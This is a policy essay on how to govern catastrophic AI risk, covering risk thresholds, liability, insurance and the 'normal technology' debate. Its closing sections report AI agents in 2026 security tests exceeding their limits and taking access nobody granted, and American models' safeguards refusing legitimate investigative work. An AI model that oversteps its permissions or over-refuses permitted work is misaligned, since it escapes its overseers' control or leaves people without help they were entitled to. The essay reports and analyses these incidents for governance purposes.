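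In *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues describe a Dutch limit on the probability of an accident that kills N or more people, set at 10⁻³/N² per installation per year. The Netherlands developed the limit for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to all sites under the EU's directive on major industrial accidents. Because the formula squares N, the allowed probability is a hundred times lower for ten times as many deaths.

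| Deaths in one accident | Tolerated frequency per site per year | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | once in a billion years |
| 1,000,000 (extrapolated) | 10⁻¹⁵ | once in a quadrillion years |

A quadrillion years is about 70,000 times the age of the universe, and B's 1 per cent a year is ten trillion times the extrapolated limit. But A might not exceed the limit anywhere. If its 2,000 deaths a year were spread evenly across two million sites, each site would cause one death every thousand years, which satisfies the formula.

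The extrapolation is arithmetically correct but almost useless as a standard for AI, because nobody could show that a system met it. Jonkman and colleagues report that even for industrial accidents, risk estimates varied by orders of magnitude depending on the model and the engineer's judgement, so the Dutch government made everyone use the same model. The result also depends heavily on the exponent. If the formula used N instead of N², the tolerated frequency for a million deaths would be once in a billion years, a million times higher.

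The Netherlands also did not apply the formula to flooding, its own worst hazard. In preliminary estimates by Jonkman and colleagues of the flood risk in each area enclosed by dikes, the worst area, IJsselmonde, would have met a limit of this shape only if the limit had been 150,000 times looser. An entire district is not comparable with a filling station. It costs far more to protect, and what a society tolerates depends on what safety costs. According to Jongejan's *How safe is safe enough?* (2008), Dutch cost-benefit studies of flood defences counted deaths in proportion to their number, with no extra weight for large disasters.

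British practice is also looser than the Dutch formula. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* divides risks into intolerable, broadly acceptable and a middle region, where operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. One British criterion set the limit of tolerable risk at one accident with 50 or more deaths every 5,000 years. The Dutch limit for 50 deaths is one accident every 2.5 million years.

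The unit to which a risk limit applies can matter as much as the formula. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre routes for hazardous materials. On the first, every kilometre just meets the risk limit. On the second, one kilometre exceeds it five times over and the rest are very safe. The second route fails a per-kilometre limit, although its total risk is lower. A limit per AI model would have a similar weakness, since twenty models that each just met it could together create twenty times the risk of one.

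AI developers have nothing as explicit as the Dutch line. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable estimated risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that no developer had openly set such a limit, and recommended eventually expressing it as probability times severity. That would be expected value again, without the extra weight the Dutch formula gives to large accidents. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which require new safeguards once a model can do certain things. Many also measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline rises with each release, every model can seem to add little while the total risk keeps growing.

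### Losses with no ceiling

B can kill at most a million people, but a real catastrophe might have no such limit. Suppose each tenfold increase in deaths is ten times less likely, so that alongside B there is a 0.1 per cent chance of ten million deaths, a 0.01 per cent chance of 100 million, and so on. Each step adds another 10,000 expected deaths, so the total depends mostly on the largest death toll the analyst includes. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

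The economist Martin Weitzman examined an extreme case of this problem in his 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and economists often assume that its value is proportional to c^−η, where c is consumption and η measures how steeply the value rises as consumption falls. This value goes to infinity as c approaches zero. Its average is still finite if the probability of near-zero consumption falls fast enough. But if the probability density near zero falls only in proportion to c^k, the average is infinite whenever η is at least k + 1.

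Weitzman argued that people with little data should expect fat tails, because they do not know how widely the possibilities are spread. On these assumptions, society should be willing to give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst case, a result he called the dismal theorem. He took the theorem as a warning that a cost-benefit study of a possible catastrophe may depend mainly on how its author treats the extremes, not as a recommendation to make such a sacrifice.

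William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions, including that the loss of wellbeing grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. People do not behave as if death were infinitely bad, since they accept small risks of it for money or convenience. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck showed that if the value of an extra dollar has any upper bound, the amount worth spending to avoid a catastrophe is finite, and a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. These replies refute the demand for unlimited sacrifice, but Weitzman's warning still applies because somebody has to choose the bound, and the answer may depend on that choice.

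The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a more practical rule for regulators in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). Under its mild form, regulators should take the full expected harm of a catastrophe seriously even when the catastrophe is unlikely, because people tend to ignore remote dangers. A stronger form adds a margin of safety, much as a household pays more for fire insurance than its expected loss. When nobody can assign probabilities, it may make sense to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. Sunstein still wants regulators to consider what a precaution costs and any new risks it creates. Applied to the example, the mild form gives the same ranking as expected value, while the margin of safety could keep B ahead of A at a probability somewhat below 0.2 per cent. How far below depends on the size of the margin, which the regulator has to choose.

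### The charge of fanaticism

Enormous stakes can also make tiny probabilities dominate every decision. Curran reports an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill that the expected number of future people is at least a quadrillion. If extinction would prevent all those lives, then cutting its probability by one in a trillion is worth a thousand lives, or half of A's yearly toll. A project whose effect nobody could detect would then compete with saving hundreds of people now. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that any certain good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough prize.

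It is hard to avoid fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show this in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* with a series of trades. Suppose each trade makes a prize ten times larger and lowers the chance of winning it by a tenth of a per cent. Each trade looks good, but after 10,000 of them the chance of winning is about 1 in 22,000, and it keeps shrinking. A person can accept every trade, which is fanatical, refuse one and so turn down a vastly better prize over a trivial difference in probability, or deny that a series of improvements ends in something better than it began with. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that the alternatives are worse and that fanaticism is correct.

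None of this counts against worrying about B. A 1 per cent chance each year is not tiny, and households insure against fires that are less likely. The charge is more serious for anyone who justifies an AI policy by multiplying a tiny reduction in risk by the number of people who might live in the future.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think that argument is unnecessary as well as unpopular. They count only American lives and put a finite price on each. They propose measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these measures would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points in that decade.

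Since five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that would save an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at the start and the benefits arrive only after ten years. Discounted at 7 per cent a year, the benefit is still $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

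Most of these assumptions are cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction is a judgement supported mainly by the remark that it is a low bar. The package would break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion is for protection against pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The calculation is therefore good evidence that governments spend too little on guarding against catastrophes in general, but it does not isolate what the AI spending would achieve.

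In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers only AI. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in the face of a risk of death of around 0.3 per cent. In his main case, he assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1 per cent over the next ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He also values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

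After allowing for the ten-year wait, the rest of an average person's life is worth about 120 years of consumption. Multiplying 120 by 1 per cent and then by a half gives 0.6, so people would give up 60 per cent of a year's GDP to eliminate the removable risk. Jones's rough formula then subtracts 20 percentage points because spending is only partly effective. The result is 40 per cent of GDP every year, which is too large for the approximation to hold. The exact solution is 15.8 per cent, or more than $4 trillion a year in the United States.

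The best amount to spend depends heavily on the assumptions. It is 8.3 per cent of GDP if the extinction risk is half that in the main case, and 5.9 per cent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. Giving modest weight to one future generation raises it to 29.5 per cent. When Jones drew the uncertain values at random 10 million times, the average was 8.1 per cent, but the best amount was zero in a third of the runs. It is also zero if the extinction risk is 0.1 per cent, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the main case. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar removes, so the figures are better evidence that the stakes could justify very large sums than that any available programme deserves them.

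Both calculations leave out what people lose if precautions slow AI down. In a later slide presentation, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. The answer is 33 per cent if people still value extra consumption as they grow richer, and 2 per cent or less if its value to them falls faster, as he thinks plausible. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even cautious people would accept about 25 per cent, because they would be trading one risk of death for another. A strict rule could therefore delay life-saving cures as well as slow economic growth.

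### Where the next $100 million should go

A larger risk should not automatically get the next dollar. Suppose a government has $100 million to spend this year and must choose between two programmes. One would prevent 500 of A's deaths. The other would cut B's probability from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, which averts 100 expected deaths. The programme against A costs $200,000 per death averted and the programme against B costs $1 million. A should get the money, although B's expected toll is five times larger. That toll measures the benefit of eliminating B entirely, which no available programme can do.

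The choice is easily reversed. A programme that cut B's probability to 0.94 per cent would avert 600 expected deaths, making B the priority. B would also take priority once the cheap ways of preventing A's deaths had run out and another $100 million prevented only 80 of them. Both programmes cost far less than $10 million per death averted, so cost-benefit analysis supports funding both, and the government has to choose only because it has no more than $100 million.

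The effect on A would also be easier to check than the effect on B. Within a few years, statisticians could see whether A's toll had fallen to 1,500. They could not detect a fall of a hundredth of a percentage point in B's probability, because B has about a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody in the next decade even if the government does nothing. Officials would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of whether a model's safeguards withstand attack. This is a reason to be more sceptical of the estimate of 100 deaths prevented for B than of the 500 for A. But a government that funded only programmes whose results it could measure would never prepare for a first catastrophe.

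Even a clear result in favor of B would settle only what the money is for. The government could fund a public-health agency to improve the screening of DNA orders, an existing standards body to test models, or a new AI authority. Existing departments could run most of Shulman and Thornley's package, and Jones's model doesn't distinguish between institutions that might spend the money. The case for a separate institution needs evidence that it would reduce the risk more than existing ones could with the same money, after accounting for the cost and delay of setting it up.

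## Does extreme harm call for a different kind of rule?

Damages and fines are ex post remedies, meaning they come after harm occurs. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes still has a reason to prevent it, and officials don't need to work out how. The stronger case for separate governance is that this approach fails for catastrophes. The damage may exceed everything the responsible company owns, the victims may be unable to sue, and there may be no smaller accident to learn from first. If so, governments need ex ante rules, which require licences, tests or safeguards before harm occurs.

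### Four conditions for relying on lawsuits

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors for choosing between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Liability has the advantage when companies know more than officials, can pay in full and expect their victims to sue. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, thought that practice roughly followed this logic, with courts handling most ordinary accidents and regulators directly controlling major hazards to health and the environment.

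Two AI harms show how the conditions work. In one, an attacker uses a model to help make a pathogen that starts a pandemic. In the other, hiring software rejects applicants because of their race, age or disability.

A developer usually knows more than officials about what its model can do and what better safeguards would cost, which favours liability. But a government may know more about who is trying to make biological weapons. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) covers this case by assuming that the company knows about one part of the possible harm and the regulator knows about another. If the company underestimates the part it cannot see, it will take too little care even if it expects to pay for all the harm. Shavell also notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that liability has an advantage when victims naturally observe how the harm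 came about. Liability is therefore weaker for hiring software, because a rejected applicant, unlike the seller, cannot compare rejection rates between groups.

The two cases differ most in whether the company could pay. If the hiring software wrongly cost 100,000 people $10,000 each, the bill would be $1 billion, which a large software company could afford. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 could cost many trillions of dollars, which no AI developer could pay.

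Victims of either harm may be unable to win a lawsuit. After a pandemic, investigators might never find out who made the pathogen, let alone which model helped, and the developer would argue that the attacker was to blame. A rejected job applicant rarely knows the reason, and one person's claim may be worth less than the lawyer's fee. Class actions like Derek Mobley's against Workday make the fee easier to cover, but they don't help applicants learn why they were rejected.

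Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar a victim receives. But those costs arise only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator costs money every year. On cost, regulation is the better option for the pandemic, because few companies build the most capable models and supervising them is cheap compared with the possible damage. Thousands of employers may use hiring software, so inspecting them all would cost far more, although a regulator could test the most popular products instead.

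The case for ex ante rules is therefore strong for the pandemic and mixed for the hiring software. Shavell's model also shows why governments often need both regulation and liability. A regulator who cannot see how dangerous each company is has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest and too lenient for the most dangerous. Liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed the standard, so the regulator can set it lower. But if liability is too weak to make any company exceed the standard, it adds nothing, and governments have to rely on regulation alone.

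### When a company cannot pay

In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the company's spending x rises, and q is the chance that victims sue. The harm is h and the company's assets are y. The formula uses min(h, y), the smaller of the two, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Society would want the company to minimise x + p(x) · h instead.

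Suppose an AI company worth $50 billion runs a 0.1 per cent risk this year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the most the company can lose is $50 billion, so its expected liability is only $50 million, even if victims are certain to sue. Its incentive to prevent the disaster is twenty times too weak. If the chance of a lawsuit is only 50 per cent, the incentive is forty times too weak.

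A safeguard that costs $100 million and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the company only $25 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. Larger damage awards would make no difference, because the company takes the same care against a $1 trillion accident as against a $50 billion one. A negligence rule, under which only careless companies pay, would not help either, because escaping liability altogether is worth at most $50 million to this company, half of what the safeguard costs.

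Economists call such a company "judgment-proof", but how well the label fits real AI developers is disputed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether they could pay a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions. OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed by raising more money from investors, but smaller startups probably could not have paid. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. He gives more weight to the race for market share, safety research that benefits competitors who did not pay for it, and overconfident founders. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion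 in cash.

His argument is persuasive for a $20 billion accident, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a great deal since he wrote. But $20 billion is the most the insurance market will cover, and a disaster could do more damage than that. A company with $300 billion could pay less than a third of the damages from a $1 trillion disaster, so its incentive to prevent one would still be too weak. And if founders would ignore a $20 billion liability that they could be made to pay, that is a further reason to require safeguards directly.

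### Learning from accidents

People often improve safety rules in response to accidents. This works well when the first accident is small compared with the later ones that the lesson prevents. But if the first accident is a pandemic that kills millions, the lesson comes too late for most of the people it could have saved, and if it causes human extinction, nobody would be left to apply the lesson.

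The amount of harm done before regulators can respond matters more than whether the harm can be undone. A suicide cannot be undone, but if a chatbot contributed to it, regulators can study the case and protect other users.

A clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. A regulator would need about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident, from the record alone, that a company's yearly risk of catastrophe was below 0.1 per cent. Ten developers would take 300 years to accumulate that many, and their models would have changed radically long before then.

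We can learn much faster from near misses, provided that they have the same causes as the catastrophe and that somebody notices and reports them. One example is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the claims and legal costs at about $71 million, which is small for a nuclear accident. But the accident made the commission worry that plant owners might not be able to pay to clean up their own sites, and it now requires at least $1.06 billion of cleanup insurance at each site.

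People with money at stake can sometimes estimate a risk well even without a long record of disasters. Trout describes a 1981 study that used nuclear insurers' premiums to infer how often they expected serious damage to a reactor core. The insurers seemed to expect it about once in 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A later review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

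In the AI break-ins of 2026, models ignored limits in pursuit of a task. A worse incident might begin the same way, which makes the break-ins useful near misses for studying loss of control. But the companies were slow to find and report them, so a duty to report such incidents would help even a government that had not yet decided on any other rule.

The break-ins provide much less evidence about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Concentration of power may not produce a recognisable near miss.

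### Making developers pay before the disaster

Some legal scholars would rather fix liability law than replace it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. Weil therefore wants courts hearing tort cases, in which injured people sue for damages, to make companies pay for that risk when they cause a smaller accident.

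Weil's 2024 summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, proposes several changes to US law. At present, victims would normally have to prove that a developer was negligent by naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Deciding not to build the model doesn't count as such a precaution. Weil would apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If an accident revealed a risk of much worse harm, the court would also award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victims' losses.

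The $50 billion company in the example faces only $50 million of its $1 billion in expected harm, which leaves $950 million uncovered. Suppose the flaw that could cause the catastrophe also has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. To cover the gap, a court would have to add $47.5 billion to the damages for that accident, which would take almost everything the company owns. If the smaller accident had a 20 per cent chance of happening, the extra damages would be $4.75 billion, and the company could pay. The method therefore works here only if near misses are at least about twenty times as likely as the catastrophe.

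Weil concedes that his approach would not work very well if developers expected few warning accidents. He also warns that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. He would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

US courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. He thinks such damages are more likely to come through legislation. The Hugging Face attack would be a natural test case, but a court would first have to estimate how much risk of catastrophe the attack revealed, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

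*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil has a good case where a developer can pay for the accident, but for the largest disasters the arithmetic favours his opponents unless near misses turn out to be common.

### What insurance can add

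Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A company could then train or release a model only if an insurer would sell it a policy. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) prefers this to safety auditors chosen by the developers, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. But in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, since a company that would owe its victims nothing has little to insure.

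Insurance can also make people less careful, since someone else pays for their mistakes. Trout argues that it reduces harm overall only if insurers can correct some existing failure and have good reason to try. He thinks insurers could help most with catastrophic accidents that injure people other than the developer's customers. Developers already have a commercial reason to fix faults that annoy customers, who can avoid an unreliable product, but bystanders have no such influence.

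Trout expects little from a broad insurance requirement that covers many companies and many kinds of harm up to about $100 million. He thinks insurers would compete on price and wait to see what claims came in, while the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He recommends requiring only the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against a short list of catastrophes. The policies could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and developers could not buy the policies from their own subsidiaries.

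No such market exists. Ordinary policies exclude many of the relevant disasters, and insurers are pulling back from AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a policy for a few hundred million dollars to cost 6 to 10 per cent of the amount covered, and thinks probably no one would sell cover much above $500 million. Governments would therefore have to press AI companies to set up a jointly owned insurer, or force existing insurers to form a pool.

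Such an insurer could pay for safety research and refuse cover to a company with poor safeguards, but its financial stake would be modest. If a $1 trillion disaster has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, the insurer's expected loss on a $2 billion policy is $2 million, far less than the $50 million its customer already faces. Its main advantages would be specialist knowledge and being less optimistic about AI than the founders. But even these have limits. Trout's review of other markets shows that insurers have done fairly well with rare disasters they had thought about, such as reactor meltdowns, and badly with those they had overlooked, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

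*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government provide compulsory cover for disasters that private insurers can't cover, and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. This avoids the problem of developers being unable to pay, since a $50 billion company could never pay $1 trillion at once but can afford $1 billion a year. The fee would be based on surveys of experts, scored in a way that rewards honest answers. But if the experts were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the company's fee would be $100 million or $10 billion.

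*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Benjamin Gil Friedman (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025) proposes that frontier companies share any liability that one of them cannot pay. This would give each company a financial reason to worry about the others' safety.

### The nuclear precedent

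The US nuclear industry already has a shared system for paying for accidents. In the 1950s, electricity companies were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the companies can owe the public after an accident and guarantees that money will be available up to that limit.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each reactor site must carry as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, even if they had no part in it. Together these provide $15.5 billion, and a 5 per cent surcharge raises the total to about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide how to pay for any further damage. In return for this limit on their liability,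 owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

After Three Mile Island, insurance adjusters quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No US accident has used up the first layer, so the shared layer remains untested. Fukushima is a better guide to a severe accident. Its damages have exceeded $90 billion, whereas the limit for a similar accident at three US reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics regard the limit as a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents.

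A liability cap for AI would deliberately recreate the problem of the company that cannot pay for the harm it causes. If liability were capped at $16.3 billion, the incentive to prevent a $1 trillion disaster would be about 61 times too weak. Sharing the cost would also be harder than in nuclear power, because there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors. Five companies would each have to promise $3 billion to raise $15 billion.

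Anyone who builds or operates a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States must have a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the country has not relied on liability to keep reactors safe. The nuclear precedent therefore supports adding pooled insurance to rules that apply before harm occurs, but it is poor evidence that insurance could replace those rules.

### Harms too small to sue over

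If harms that escape lawsuits need ex ante rules, many ordinary AI harms need them too. In Harm C, 50 million people lose $100 each, for a total of $5 billion. If only one victim in a thousand sues and wins, the company responsible pays $5 million. Its incentive to prevent the harm is then a thousand times too weak, compared with twenty times in the catastrophe example.

Shavell explains that courts could, in theory, close the gap by dividing the damages by the chance of having to pay them. Here that would mean awarding $100,000 for a $100 loss, which few judges would accept. Class actions are more realistic, but they still need victims who know they have lost something and can show who was responsible. Trout thinks insurance fails for the same reason when harms are spread thinly or have complex causes. His example is the decline of local newsrooms, where it is unclear whom anyone could sue.

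Regulators would still have to learn about extreme harms differently from other harms. They could make sellers of hiring software publish rejection rates, then tighten or relax the rule based on a year of figures. A mistake would hurt people in the meantime, but officials could correct it. For an engineered pandemic, they would have to require safeguards before they had any such figures, and use tests and near misses to improve those safeguards. That is a good argument for stricter rules earlier, but the same regulator could apply both approaches.

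The argument also applies to AI that isn't AGI. A company's incentive to prevent harm is weakest when it could cause far more damage than the company is worth. If a startup worth $500 million had a specialised biology model that could help to cause a $1 trillion pandemic, its incentive would be 2,000 times too weak.

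## How far can general law and AI regulation cover catastrophic risk?

Laws that aren't specific to AI can also apply before harm occurs. Governments already control who may work with dangerous pathogens, set security standards for power grids and prosecute people who break into computers. If such laws, supplemented by general AI regulation, could prevent an AI catastrophe, a separate regime would add expense but little benefit.

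### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for relying on ordinary institutions. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal technologies, and they expect it to transform the economy over several decades. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that people could control only through drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

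They argue first that AI spreads slowly, because companies have to turn new methods into products and people then have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their staff. By August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do only after they suspect an infection.

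Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They propose preventing catastrophe by limiting the power people give AI systems, using methods engineers already know. A company can give an agent access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and stop it automatically when it crosses a limit. For example, a company might let an agent that pays invoices pay only approved suppliers, up to a daily total. With these limits, the company would not need a guarantee that the agent had good aims.

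Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can build models that nobody can misuse, because a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They would therefore put the main defences downstream of the model, in email filters, software updates and checks on people who order biological materials.

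Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that further research could show the risk to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think nuclear war is speculative in this sense, because the uncertainty there comes from events that have yet to happen.

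### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond to catastrophic risk mainly by building resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download).

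They expect nonproliferation to fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think the attempt would do harm. If most companies relied on the same few models, one flaw would expose all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the models, and a handful of developers would gain more economic and political power. If AI is a normal technology, these are among its most serious dangers, and a drastic policy against superintelligence would make them worse.

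Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models and competing regulators would help society manage a normal technology but would make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend such measures "cautiously", with readiness to change course. They are more confident about early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and transparency from developers, which they think would be useful whatever AI becomes. Two of these put duties on AI developers, so even the leading critics of drastic intervention would accept part of a frontier statute.

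They refuse to base policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant. But resilience also costs money, and a government can't decide how much to spend on hospitals, power grids and DNA screening without some view of how likely an attack is.

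In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson challenged Kapoor and Narayanan in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, concluding that AI isn't normal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee. He thought this could justify extraordinary regulation, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it is based on harms that have not yet happened, the more it burdens people who did not cause them, and the more it bypasses normal lawmaking.

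Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a factory or win over a hospital's managers. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. They point out that software for finding security flaws has outperformed unaided humans for years, and that anyone could download it, but defenders gained from it because they had better access to their own systems. They expect a rougher transition this time for schools, hospitals and small public agencies, which have weak defences.

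They acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the US federal government is bad at all of these. An order to a few AI companies is far easier to issue. This weakens their case in practice, since a government may be able to issue such orders but not build resilience, even if resilience is the better policy. They think restricting access may help in the short run, but it would give only a few months to prepare because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

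### How the forecasts have held up

Economic events up to the spring of 2026 fitted the forecast of slow change. Even Thompson agreed that growth was average, US unemployment was below 5 per cent and employment was rising in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are useful tests of their view, but they have little bearing on hacking and extreme persistence, the abilities that caused trouble in 2026.

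The break-ins during security tests are harder for them to explain. In 2025 they wrote that risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", but these incidents happened during development. They also argued that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gave it access to important ones, and that a robot that tried to steal paperclips would be shut down and redesigned at once. OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them, and the company needed weeks to understand what the agents were doing. Customers' gradual decisions about whether to trust a product cannot filter out dangers that appear while it is still being developed.

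Narayanan and Kapoor's engineering advice has held up better. Ordinary security practice is meant to prevent errors like leaving an internet connection open by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's cases. OpenAI's case is less reassuring, but the remedy still includes stronger isolation and closer monitoring, both of which they recommend.

One detail supports their warning about restrictions. According to a letter from five US senators, published by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), the company that OpenAI's agents attacked had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the safeguards on American models made them refuse too much of the work.

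The most fundamental reply is a forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start to improve itself in a loop, eventually producing models so capable that present estimates of AI's limits will no longer apply. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the two camps wrote together, the *AI 2027* side expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth.

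Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved a little towards their critics. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards that point. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. That is some evidence against an imminent loop of self-improvement, but it is little reason to worry less about cyberattacks, because it is easy to check whether an attacker has broken into a computer.

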